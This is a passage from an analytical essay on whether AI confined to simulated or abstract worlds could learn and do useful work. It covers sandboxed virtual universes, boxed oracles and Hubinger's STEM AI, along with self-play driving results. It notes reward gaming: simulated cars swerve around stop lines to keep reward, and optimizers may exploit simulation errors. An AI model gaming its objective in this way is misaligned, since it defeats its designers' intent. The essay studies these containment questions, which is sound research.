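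Results are less favourable on tests that require an answer. *Chronologic* (2026) measures how well language models represent the past. Recent reasoning models score above 90% on its questions about historical knowledge and on filling gaps in passages. Talkie does much worse when it has to write its own answers, and seems to struggle with the complexity of even the gap-filling questions. It is better at composing passages that could have appeared in a given period, and beats other downloadable models and even GPT-4o at this task.

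Missing facts can't easily explain why Talkie struggles with a question about the period its training text covers. *Chronologic* links the problem to how the model was trained to follow instructions. Talkie also learned from scanned pages, which contain errors from converting the scans to text, and it is being compared with newer models trained specifically to reason. Modern text may also be better for learning some general skills, for example because it contains so much computer code. None of these explanations would show that not knowing about events after 1930 makes a model less able to learn.

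A cleaner comparison would train two models of the same size on equal amounts of equally accurate text, one using text from before 1930 and the other using text from today. Researchers could give both models the rules of a newly invented game and see which learned to play it with less practice. Even then, the model trained on older text would be very different from a sealed AI, because it could build on extensive writing about money, families, animals, machines and most other features of human life.

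### Raising a capable AI in an abstract world

Nobody has yet trained a highly capable agent wholly inside an abstract world and then given it facts about ours. Most of the experiments that came closest used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and in the most practical ones only a tiny share of the training was abstract, between 0.1% and 0.3% for Jiang and colleagues and about 1% for Shinnick and colleagues. A sealed AI would instead get nearly all its training in an abstract world and see only a little human text at the end. Jiang and colleagues found that additional exercises did not always help, so we can't assume that a thousand times as much would give a larger benefit. Long training in one world might instead leave the AI with habits that it would first have to unlearn, as happened on a small scale when the practice with duplicates made a model worse at addition.

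Nearly all these models also learned by predicting sequences prepared by others. They didn't explore a world, pursue goals in it or carry out experiments. The generator that Cowsik and colleagues built does choose what its partner studies, but only to produce useful training data. These experiments therefore don't show whether a confined AI would become a better learner by acting in its simulated universe.

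Moving from abstract to real data was also much easier for these models than it would be for cousin_it's AI. Both Lee and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues gave their models new input and output layers, then trained all the models' parameters on the new text. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so unfamiliar text produces a large error, which training reduces. cousin_it's AI couldn't learn this way because its prior covers only a single world. An AI with a broad prior could, although someone would still have to connect it to the new data or write the data into its universe.

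A decisive experiment would need at least three copies of one large, untrained model. The first would be trained in an abstract world and the second on human writing, with equal computing power, while the third would stay untrained. The experimenters would then train the first and third copies on the same writing as the second, and record how much of it each needed to match the second copy on the same tests. If the first needed only a small part of the writing and the third needed nearly all of it, cousin_it would be right that an abstract world can produce general ability. If both needed about the same amount, the abstract world would have taught the model little that it could use on real tasks.

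## Simulations built to resemble the real world

The worlds in those experiments were abstract, but a simulated universe could include a virtual Helsinki full of characters who speak ordinary Finnish, each run by a language model trained on Finnish books and conversations. An AI that developed there could learn Finnish by listening and talking, much as a child does.

Such an AI is confined but not fully sealed off from the real world, because its makers have put facts about Finnish into the characters. It gets data from them even if nobody gives it a dictionary. Under the limit in bits, it can learn no more about real Finnish than its world and its own design contain. If the characters all get a case ending wrong, the AI will too, and no amount of conversation with them will reveal the mistake.

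A lifelike world also avoids a problem with cousin_it's prior, which gives our world zero probability. An AI with that prior can't treat a dictionary as being about our Finland, but in the virtual Helsinki it wouldn't need to. It could be certain that the simulation was all there is and still speak Finnish that a real Finn would understand, because only the simulation's makers need to know that the two languages match.

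Researchers already build facts about the real world into simulators. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a driving program that adapts to an unfamiliar city by practising against copies of itself in a simulator based on the city's map. The map supplies the street layout, but the program gets no examples of how people drive there.

### Cannell's virtual Earths

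The year before cousin_it and Sotala's exchange, Jacob Cannell proposed a much more ambitious simulation in a LessWrong post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*. A community of AIs would be raised in a world so much like ours that they would believe they were human. His main concern was safety, but he also expected the AIs to do useful research at high speed. He imagined some worlds devoted to studying the brain and others to designing computers.

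In the comments, Cannell wrote that the makers would fill the simulated sky with the best astronomical data available, so an AI looking through a telescope would see the same view as from the real Earth. AI astronomers might then notice patterns that human astronomers had missed. But they could never discover a real comet missing from the data, because their sky would have no trace of it.

One commenter objected that the simulated world wouldn't completely match ours, so a cure for cancer developed there would be unlikely to work here. People would still have to test and modify everything, which would waste much of the AIs' speed.

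A cancer cure that AIs find in a simulation may fail in the real world, depending on how the program determines the behaviour of the simulated cells. If programmers have written in what biologists believe about cancer, the AIs can work out consequences that no biologist has noticed, and some of those could be valuable. But a cure that relies on a mistaken belief will work only in the simulation. If the program instead calculates each cell's behaviour from accurate physics and an accurate starting state, a cure could also work in the real world, but the simulation would need an enormous amount of computing power.

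People knew the rules of chess for centuries and still learned from AlphaZero, so another commenter went too far in thinking that anyone able to build such a world would have little left to learn from running it. Johnicholas, who later wrote the story about the cosmic ray, raised the difficulty that the AIs might respond to the problem of cancer by building a simulated universe of their own and waiting for its inhabitants to find the cure.

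Cannell returned to the idea in 2022 with an essay, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* ("LOVE in a Simbox"). He now argued that a simulation's exact physics doesn't matter much, because an intelligent agent learns whatever physics it finds. A useful world could be as simple as a text adventure run by a language model, or a building game like Minecraft.

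But he also thought that what an agent can do in practice depends completely on its training data. He wrote that a genius such as Einstein or John von Neumann, if raised in a village around 400 BCE, might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and would more likely become a farmer.

The example partly supports both sides of the 2011 dispute. The villager has Einstein's brain, as cousin_it's claim about ability requires, but can't do Einstein's physics, which is Sotala's point about success. The example is only an intuition, and it doesn't address whether a childhood without books would also have made the villager slower to learn physics later.

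### Lee's argument from driverless cars

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that practice in a simulation can take an AI far beyond human ability at most real tasks. He gave his reasons in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, in reply to a reader. The reader had argued that the real world follows physical laws just as chess follows rules, so programmers could extend AlphaZero's method to everything else by simulating the physics and letting an AI practise.

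Lee agreed that this works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI had trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then solve a real one, with significant caveats. His main example of the limits was Waymo, the driverless-car company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. Its cars crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they still had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers.

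Lee argued that an accurate simulation of a police officer directing traffic has to include the officer's brain as well as his body, and that no computer can simulate a human brain. Programmers have to simplify, so simulated people sometimes behave differently from real ones. Driving well in a simulator is therefore a different problem from driving well on the road, and probably an easier one, whereas chess on a digital board is still real chess.

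He made a related point about rockets. Fuel sloshing inside a tank can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know about this can include it in a simulator, but they can also allow for it in the rocket's design. If they don't know about it, they will probably leave it out of both, and simulated launches won't reveal the problem before a real rocket fails. (A simulator can still reveal failures that come from known parts interacting in ways nobody foresaw.) Lee concluded that for many real problems, simulation can't replace collecting data from the world, because people need that data to build a good simulator.

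His facts about Waymo are several years old. Newer experiments test the argument more directly, because their AI drivers learned without recordings of people driving.

### Learning to drive without human examples

The most impressive of them came from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians all learn at once. One neural network with six million parameters controls every one of them. The simulated world is simple:

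1. The program places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight maps, which it also stretches, flips and distorts.
2. Each has to reach a series of destinations. It earns reward for progress and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres.
3. The weights on these rewards vary at random. Some drivers are cautious, others are willing to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
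4. Each driver knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it has to learn to cope with neighbours it can't predict.

GIGAFLOW simulates traffic 360,000 times faster than real time. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

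Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the program, with no further training, on three independent driving simulators. It beat the best specialised system on each. Two of them, nuPlan and Waymax, use scenes recorded on real roads, with gaps and errors from the sensors. The researchers examined all 187 of the program's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that only five were both avoidable and the program's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the program's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

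This is a problem for part of Lee's argument, because the program learned to drive well in scenes from real streets even though nobody had simulated a human brain. The drivers around it in training weren't very realistic, but their random variety seems to have largely made up for that. Much of how people drive probably follows from the shape of roads, the size of cars and wanting to arrive without a crash, just as popular chess openings follow from the rules of chess.

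The evidence has gaps, however. In Waymax the other cars follow the paths of recorded human drivers, but a formula decides how they speed up and brake, so the program didn't have to deal with real human reactions. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes last only 8 to 14 seconds. In a longer test the program averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. But the same program, set to put safety first, also controlled everyone else on the road in that test, and human drivers might also have fewer accidents if everyone around them drove carefully and in the same way they did.

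### Rules of the road that practice didn't teach

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar method, aiming eventually to drive a real car around their city (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*). They trained their programs on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. On the official test routes of CARLA, the third of the simulators, their transformer scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The transformer completed 84% of each route on average but lost most of its points for breaking rules.

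Their networks were only about a tenth as large as GIGAFLOW's and had much less training, so the low scores don't show how well the method can work. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of the transformer's red-light violations and found that about 84% came from a difference between the two simulators. In training, a car lost reward only if it touched the stop line while the light was red, but CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line and isn't fully in the junction when the light changes.

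In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to drive around the stop line, which in the simulator crossed only the lane leading into the junction. This let the car keep its reward. It had learned the simulator's rule about red lights, which differed from the real one.

The simulated drivers did learn some real traffic rules without being rewarded for following them. In 127 of the 128 tests where a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning. Turning across another lane risks a collision, so a driver can discover this rule from its other goals.

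The results for giving way were different. The researchers set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no crashes, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the result in only one encounter. Two cars avoid a crash as long as one waits and the other goes, and copies of the same program can settle on any rule for which one waits. Human drivers follow a convention that can't be worked out from the shape of the road or the wish to avoid crashes. A program that drives as if traffic on the main road will wait for it could do very well among its copies but soon cause an accident among human drivers in Tartu.

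This supports Lee. A program can learn through practice whatever follows from the simulator's facts and goals, but someone has to supply the local customs. The Tartu team deliberately gave no reward for stopping at these lines, and they admit that they haven't found a general way to calculate whether a driver has given way correctly. Human examples could fill the gap. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines such examples with practice. *SPACeR* (2025) describes departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using such programs on real roads, and it rewards cars for driving in ways that a large reference model rates as human-like.

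### From the simulator to a physical machine

None of these driving results comes from a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say so, and mention other research that moved skills from simulation to physical machines, including a four-legged robot that walked over difficult ground in 2020 and a racing drone in 2023. Kaufmann and colleagues, who made the drone, described its racing as "champion-level". These results show that skills learned in simulation can work in the real world, though flying and walking don't require knowing who gives way to whom.

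Variety helps here too. The Tartu team randomly varied the cars' grip on the road and their response to the steering wheel and pedals, and hid these settings from the program. A program trained on a single kind of car can memorise exactly how far to turn the wheel, but one trained without access to the settings must adjust to how the car responds, which also works on cars it has never driven. Without hidden variation in steering and acceleration, the Tartu programs made no meaningful progress even in another simulator, CARLA.

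Vision is another difficulty. Both GIGAFLOW and the Tartu system receive lists of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, whereas a real car has to work these out from cameras and other sensors. The Tartu programs also assume that nothing is hidden and that every measurement is correct. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adding artificial camera images from models trained on real data, which would be another way of bringing facts about the real world into the simulator. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since trained drivers through self-play directly from images. But simulating sensors takes a lot of computation, and *SimScale* (2025) lists the computation needed for interaction and the accuracy of the simulation as limits on this kind of self-play.

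These results weaken Lee's argument without refuting it. A simulator needs real data, and a program trained in one can miss whatever the simulator's makers left out. But the simulated world doesn't have to match reality as closely as he supposed, at least for ordinary traffic. The experiments don't test his harder cases, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light or a contract negotiation, where success depends on what particular people are thinking.

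### The price of realism

Simulating a lifelike world takes computing power that the AI could otherwise use for thinking. Chalmers (2010) pointed out in *The Singularity* that the computer running a virtual world limits the speed and capacity of any AI inside it, and that simulating something like an entire physical world would put an enormous load on it.

Suppose simulating the world uses 99% of a computer's power, leaving 1% for the confined AI. An AI connected to the real world could use all of the same computer's power, because the computer wouldn't have to simulate the world. If thinking speed is proportional to computing power, a problem that takes the connected AI one day will take the confined AI 100 days. Doubling the computing power would speed up both AIs equally, so the confined AI would still be a hundred times slower.

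The makers could reduce the gap by slowing the world down. Suppose one tick of the world takes 99 units of computing and one step of thought takes 1. With one step per tick, the mind gets 1% of the computing. With 99 steps per tick, it gets half, but sees much less of its world per thought. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes this trade-off in general terms. An agent that speeds up relative to its surroundings can think its decisions through more carefully, but has less new information to base them on. A slower world would therefore suit an AI proving theorems much better than one learning Finnish by conversation.

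Several minds can also share one simulated world. With the same computing requirements, a world with 99 minds uses half its computing for thought, although each mind gets only about half a per cent of the total. Sharing a world therefore helps a community of researchers more than it helps any one of them.

Cannell's 2010 plan depended on a convincing world needing no more computing power than the minds in it, which would leave the minds at least half of the machine. The program would draw in detail only what somebody was looking at, so the computing power it needed would depend on the number of observers and hardly at all on the size of the world. He cited dreams as evidence that this is possible, since a dreaming brain produces a world and experiences it at the same time. But a dreamer rarely checks whether the dream is consistent, and would learn little chemistry from a dreamed laboratory.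 For the AIs' experiments to teach them about real chemicals, the program would have to make the results correct as well as convincing.

GIGAFLOW gains speed by leaving out weather, faces and camera images, and it can simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expect that simulating the same amount of experience with realistic sensor images would take substantially more computation.

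### Minds outside the physics

Chalmers also considered a less computationally demanding arrangement, common in existing virtual worlds, in which one process runs a simple physics and separate processes run the minds. In GIGAFLOW, for example, the cars move according to the simulated physics, while the network that controls them runs outside it, so the computer doesn't have to simulate a brain atom by atom, or cell by cell as in the Game of Life.

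An AI in such a world would have trouble improving itself, because it couldn't study or rebuild its mind by experimenting on the objects around it. If it opened its simulated head, it would find nothing there that did any thinking. Chalmers expects that it would come to believe in some form of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world, which would be true in its own world.

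An AI in the simulation could build computers out of simulated parts and write a better AI to run on them, but running the new AI would require simulating the physics of those computers, which takes a lot of computation. Alternatively, the simulation's makers could let the original AI inspect and change its own code directly.

Hutter asked what would happen to a society of intelligent programs running on a fixed amount of computing power. He expected it to develop as human societies do, with new inventions, fashions and art. Copying objects would be easy, but building faster computers would be difficult or impossible. Better algorithms would help, but he thought runaway growth in intelligence was implausible under these conditions. If the computer running the simulation became faster and everything in the simulated world sped up equally, the inhabitants wouldn't notice.

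He also thought that isolated inhabitants who knew how their world's program worked would have no reason to search for a theory of everything, because they would already have one.

### Worlds with nothing left to teach

Hutter used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as an example of a world that an AI can exhaust. Each of the nine squares holds a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions, and a program can store a best move for every one in a small table. Two players with that table will always draw. More practice or a faster computer won't improve their play, because nothing in this world can be more intelligent than a player with the table.

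No computer can play chess perfectly, so a chess program can always improve. Hutter considered the real world vastly richer than chess, and perhaps infinitely richer.

An AI can stop learning much from a simulated world long before it has mastered all of it. In the GIGAFLOW driving simulation, most experience soon consists of cars driving in orderly lines, and the program already predicts the outcome accurately. It learns almost nothing from these moments, so the training method discards up to 80% of the experience and concentrates on events the program didn't predict well. A simpler world would have fewer kinds of surprises, so the program would have run out of useful lessons sooner.

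A world with short rules can still be hard to exhaust. The Game of Life has simpler rules than chess, but it can run any program, so cousin_it's AI would never run out of theorems to prove there.

The virtual Helsinki could run out of things to teach the AI in a different way. Its characters might keep producing new sentences forever, but once the AI had learned all the words and habits of speech the makers had built in, further conversation would teach it nothing more about real Finnish. Real Finns would keep coining new slang, and the AI would hear it only if somebody updated the characters.

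## Putting real problems to a confined AI as precise questions

A virtual Helsinki builds facts about Finland into a confined AI's world. cousin_it's idea was to put whatever facts a problem needs into the question, which takes much less work. The discussion that cousin_it had recommended to Sotala was under another LessWrong post, *Asking Precise Questions*.

The post describes an imaginary box that is as smart as a million Einsteins cooperating for a century on every question, but can solve only precisely specified problems. To specify a problem, someone writes a program that gives any proposed answer a numerical score. The box then searches for the answer with the highest score.

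*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* applies the same format to the subset-sum problem, which means finding numbers in a list that add up to a target. If the list is 3, 9, 14, 20 and 27 and the target is 43, the answer is 9, 14 and 20. The scoring program could give 1 for a correct selection and 0 for any other, minus a small penalty for each computing step. This list has only 32 possible selections, so an AI can try them all. A list of 60 numbers has about a quintillion, but each is still easy to check. The question contains all the information needed to solve it, so an AI sealed off from the real world can do as well as one connected to it.

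Some questions sound precise but have no practical scoring program. According to the post, you can't ask the box for a program that plays Go well, but you can ask for one that beats a particular Go program even with a nine-stone handicap. Perfect play is well specified, as a commenter suggested, but no real computer could check for it. A computer can run some games against one opponent and count the wins. But the winning program might exploit a weakness in that opponent and play badly against everyone else, much as some of the Tartu cars kept their reward by driving around the stop line.

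### Ten numbers for a harbour

The post's example of a suitable question is to find the settings of ten parameters that best explain some data. Suppose a harbour has recorded the height of its water every hour for a year, which makes 8,760 measurements. The Moon and the Sun raise tides in regular cycles, and four of the strongest last about 12.42, 12.00, 23.93 and 25.82 hours. A simple formula for the height at hour t is

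h(t) = a + bt + Σ cᵢ cos(2π(t − dᵢ)/Pᵢ), summed over the four cycles.

Here a is the average level at the start and b is any steady rise or fall. Pᵢ is the length of a cycle, cᵢ is its size and dᵢ is an hour at which it peaks. Astronomers know the four lengths already, so that leaves ten numbers to find. The scoring program works as follows:

1. It takes ten proposed numbers and uses the formula to predict the height at every hour.
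2. It subtracts each prediction from the measured height and squares the difference.
3. It adds up the squares and returns the total with a minus sign, so a perfect fit scores 0 and anything worse scores less.

An AI made of Game of Life cells could answer this without knowing that the numbers describe water or that there is a Moon. The harbour master could then use the ten numbers to predict next year's tides. cousin_it was right that such an AI could be useful for more than pure mathematics.

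But the AI is no longer fully sealed, because the scoring program contains the measurements. At 10 bits each, they hold up to 87,600 bits of information about the harbour. The programmer also supplied the lengths of the cycles and decided how to count errors. Because errors are squared, a one-metre error in a single hour counts as much as ten-centimetre errors in 100 hours, so a single storm could distort the result. And if the programmer had left out an important cycle, the AI would still have returned the best numbers for the faulty formula.

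The post also suggests asking for a short program that predicts the data, which demands less of the question's writer. The score could be the negative of the sum of the program's length and the bits needed to correct its predictions, much like the sum behind epiplexity. The AI might then discover the cycles for itself. It would still need the measurements, and as with the bookshops, they might not be enough to show what would happen if somebody changed, say, the shape of the harbour wall.

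### "Analyse the result of this experiment"

The post gives this as a request that the box can't handle. Suppose 65 of 100 patients recover on a new drug, compared with 45 of 100 on a dummy pill. One part of the analysis is easy to make precise. A short program can calculate that, if the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

A doctor would want to know much more. Perhaps the nurses knew who was getting the drug and were quicker to judge those patients recovered. Perhaps the patients on the dummy pill were older, or some of the sickest people on the drug dropped out and nobody counted them. Somebody with the right records could turn each suspicion into a precise question, for example by scoring formulas that predict recovery from age and treatment. But a program to score analyses in general would have to cover every way an experiment can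 go wrong, and how much each one matters. People know what to suspect because they have dealt with nurses, patients and laboratories. A sealed AI hasn't, so the person asking has to work out what to suspect.

An AI supplied with enough data can handle a vague request as it stands. One commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* thought that a box limited to scored questions would probably never exist, and that people were more likely to get powerful forecasters that predict the next symbol in a stream. Language models fit that description fairly well. People can ask one to analyse an experiment without writing a scoring program because it has trained on many analyses by people and on a lot of writing about what such requests mean.

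### A single question or a series

The post asks what people would do with one question, and then with as many as they liked. cousin_it's single question was about SAT, the logical-formula problem from the exchange with Wei Dai. Nobody knows whether there is a method that solves SAT in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If there is, similar methods exist for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, a possibility known as P = NP. In that case, cousin_it wanted the method with the smallest power. (If the power is 2, doubling the problem's size multiplies the time by four, but if it is 20, by about a million.) If no such method exists, cousin_it wanted a small, fast program for finding short proofs of important theorems.

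Someone objected that even the best outcome would be a much weaker version of the box. That may be enough for the plan to work, since people could run the program on ordinary computers and use it repeatedly. But the program would contain no more facts about the world than the box did.

Another commenter pointed out that you can combine a million questions into one by adding up their scores, but you then can't ask follow-up questions. With unlimited access, people could use one answer to help write the next scoring program, and so formalise questions that they can't formalise today.

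### Protein folding and plasma

The most concrete dispute in the comments began when a commenter, apparently cousin_it, claimed that a magical optimizer could do a lot of good. The commenter suggested using it to solve protein folding and model plasma containment, and later to help design new technology. Another commenter, Nesov, agreed that these would be useful, but thought that advancing technology also made irreversible disasters easier.

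Someone else doubted that people could state such problems precisely. For the major problems in synthetic biology or nanotechnology, they thought we couldn't yet describe the dynamics of many physical systems well enough, or didn't know which characteristics of those systems mattered most. They expected an optimizer to solve many subproblems and speed up almost every field, but not to solve many problems on its own.

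Plasma is an example of the doubter's problem. It is gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and a fusion reactor has to hold it in place, usually with magnets. A scoring program could take a magnet design, simulate the plasma and return how long it stayed hot. Physicists know the laws that govern each particle, but there are too many particles to track individually, so the simulation has to simplify. If it leaves out some form of turbulence or the way the plasma damages the wall, the AI may find a design that works in the simulation and fails in a reactor. A more intelligent AI could make this worse, because it would be better at finding designs that exploit the simulation's errors.

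Protein folding suits cousin_it's case better. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Many proteins settle close to the shape with the lowest energy, so a scoring program could calculate the energy of a proposed shape and return the negative of that energy as the score. But the energy formulas that computers can handle are approximations, so a wrong shape may score better than the real one.

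In principle, the person asking could supply the equations of quantum mechanics, the masses and charges of the particles, the sequence of the chain and a description of the surrounding water. That might take only a few pages. Ordinary computers have no hope of calculating the energy exactly, but a million Einsteins might find good shortcuts by reasoning. So a problem can take an enormous amount of thought even if it requires very few facts about our world.

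### What AlphaFold needed

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in a competition to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For many of the proteins, its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

AlphaFold's training resembled the harbour question, but it had to find about 93 million numbers, the settings of a network, instead of ten. The score depended mainly on how closely the predicted protein shapes matched measured ones. Scientists had measured about 170,000 structures and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971. Much of this work was slow, such as growing protein crystals and recording how they scatter X-rays.

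AlphaFold also drew on large databases of protein sequences that biologists had collected from different species. These sequences contain the mutations that survived natural selection, out of a vast number that occurred. If two links of a chain touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so related sequences contain clues about which parts are close together.

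AlphaFold supports cousin_it's claim that people could put protein folding to a machine as a precise question. It also supports Sotala, because its developers had to supply half a century of measurements as well as computing power. A fully sealed AI could have come up with the idea for the network, but couldn't have trained it without those measurements. We don't know whether such an AI could have solved folding from the equations of physics alone, since AlphaFold doesn't solve those equations.

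AlphaFold's success also doesn't prove that folding is easy in general. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* disputes the argument that evolution's success shows folding is tractable and that AlphaFold confirms it. According to the critique, the argument assumes that evolution's success requires a simple rule that a machine could learn, and that folding is easy for every protein relevant to life. Even if both assumptions are right, other proteins may be harder. Living things need proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins may be unusually predictable. A scoring program built from measurements of natural proteins is a much weaker guide to chains unlike anything in nature.

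### A prover that returns one bit

The Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle takes precise questions to an extreme. It emerges at the end of an imaginary conversation between two characters. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob keeps finding ways for its answers to do harm. Alice puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then inside three layers of simulation, and then limits it to a few bits. The final design has four steps:

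1. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for modern mathematics.
2. The AI produces a proof.
3. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite destroys the rest.

Bob accepts that this might be safe, but considers it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Alice replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead, but says his own, the mathematics of AI at MIRI, would gain perhaps a week or a month, because researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove and spend most of their time thinking of theorems.

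Bob sets a very high standard. An invention that put several fields of mathematics decades ahead would be among the most valuable ever made, even if it didn't save the world. A one-bit answer can also have immediate practical value. Suppose engineers write a program to control a train's brakes and state the theorem that it never releases them while the doors are open. If the oracle returns 1, the engineers know the theorem is true, though they still have to check that the sensors and brakes behave as it assumes.

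A 0 is much less useful, since the theorem may be false, true but unprovable from the axioms, or too hard for the AI. The oracle also discards the proof, which is usually what mathematicians most want. One commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* feared that the box would produce proofs nobody could understand, and another recalled that this had already happened with the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of logic. A computer found most of the first proof, and it took about two years for someone to present a version that people could understand, but they at least had a proof to study, which the oracle would not give them.

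The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, mentions a similar device, an oracle that determines whether any given program will ever stop. He asks which program it would be most useful for civilisation to test, and whether such an oracle could help cure cancer. It could settle many mathematical questions, because a program can search for a counterexample and stop if it finds one. To ask about cancer, someone would have to describe cancer in the program's code.

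### Hubinger's STEM AI

A less extreme plan keeps the scientific facts and leaves out people. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls it STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its inner workings to make sure it never reasoned about anything else. Hubinger's main reason was safety, since a model with no information about human behaviour would be less able to deceive people. But he also asked whether it could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

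He warned that confining an AI to such problems could massively limit its usefulness. But he thought the economic benefits of work on protein folding or nanotechnology "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI", and that such work might cure major illnesses. He gave no estimate to support the comparison. In 2020 he also considered it an open question how well machine learning would do at hard scientific problems compared with language.

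He ruled out using a STEM AI for research on making other AIs do what people want, because that requires thinking about people. He considered whether it could help indirectly, for example by working on whole brain emulation, but was unsure that this would succeed. Sotala's three requests fall outside the plan too, because each depends on what people say, buy or want.

STEM AI is supplied with data in the sense used here, because even abstract chemistry problems contain facts about real atoms. In medicine, it is hard to separate scientific data from information about how people behave. The AI needs to know human biology to find a cure that works in human bodies, but medical records also show how people eat, work and follow their doctors' instructions. If the makers leave out all such records, they lose some of the evidence about which treatments work.

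### Who supplies the facts

Posing a problem as a precise question shifts the need for facts about the world from the AI to the person who writes the question. That person needs to know which measurements to include, what the formula may leave out and which answers would be worth having.

One commenter on *Asking Precise Questions* tried to avoid this work by proposing to write the best possible scoring system for quality of life and ask for the steps that would maximise the score. Someone objected that this would require a precise description of the commenter's existence and every step the commenter could take. The commenter thought the box could work out everything except the measures of a good life, as long as the test was well defined. For a sealed AI, the objection is correct, because a program can't score a plan for somebody's life unless it contains enough information about that life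 to calculate what the plan would do.

Even a question with an easily checked answer can have this problem. The genie in Aaronson's thought experiment can answer only by pointing to evidence that would convince any competent person. Aaronson would like to ask it where to find the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. A ship could confirm the right answer by going there. But a scoring program inside a computer would need a map of the sea floor with the wreck marked on it, and that map would already contain the answer.

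A commenter on the post recalled Robert Sheckley's science fiction story "Ask a Foolish Question", in which anyone who knows exactly what to ask already has most of the answer. Another suspected that this isn't always true, and that at some point the answers to precise questions would be enough to keep widening the range of questions people can ask precisely. In the harbour example, this could begin if the AI's short program contained a fifth cycle that nobody had noticed, because people could then include it in the next formula and look for its cause. But the cycle would have to be in the measurements already, and if the next question required the depth of the water outside the harbour, somebody would have to go and measure it.

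## Earning money

Sotala's request for the best way to make a lot of money would be hard to put to a confined AI as a precise question, because a scoring program would have to predict how customers, suppliers and rivals would respond to each plan. The task also differs from the harbour problem because a good business idea loses value once competitors copy it, whereas predicting the tides doesn't change them. To make a lot of money, an AI usually has to know or do something that most competitors can't.

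### What a tip is worth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the value of knowing something that others don't. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can bet at even odds, winning a dollar for each dollar staked. If the results always arrive without errors, the gambler can stake everything and double the money with every bet.

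Now suppose the wire is noisy, so that a tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q. Staking everything still gives the highest average wealth, but only because of a few enormous winners. With tips that are right 60% of the time, the chance of getting through ten bets without going broke is about 0.6%. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the long-run growth rate per bet, measured in doublings, is

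G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f).

The best stake is f = 2q − 1, which gives

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q.

This is the mutual information, in bits, between the tip and the result. Kelly showed that the same holds for any number of outcomes if the odds are fair, meaning each outcome pays out in inverse proportion to its probability.

If a gambler bets on coin tosses at even odds with a tip that is right 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of current wealth. Wealth then grows at a rate of about 0.029 bits, or 2%, per bet, which typically multiplies it by about 7.5 over 100 bets. Without the tip, the chance of winning is 50%, so the best stake and the growth rate are both zero.

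Reasoning still matters, because a gambler who bets 40% of their money on each of the same tips will slowly lose money. A sealed AI could derive Kelly's formula and avoid that mistake. But it would have no tips, and reasoning alone can't make a fair bet profitable in the long run.

If the bookmaker's odds are wrong, a gambler who knows the true probabilities can profit without a tip, but that knowledge is also information about the world. A weak tip can be worthless if the bookmaker takes a cut. If a winning $1 bet returns $1.60 instead of $2, a tip that is right 60% of the time returns an average of only 96 cents per dollar bet, so it's better not to bet.

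Kelly thought his theory might apply to other economic situations where people can reinvest their profits and choose how much to risk. The theory fits running a shop less well, since a shopkeeper can earn a living by doing useful work without making better predictions than the shop next door. The shopkeeper still needs to know what people nearby will buy and what those goods cost.

### Why markets pay for information

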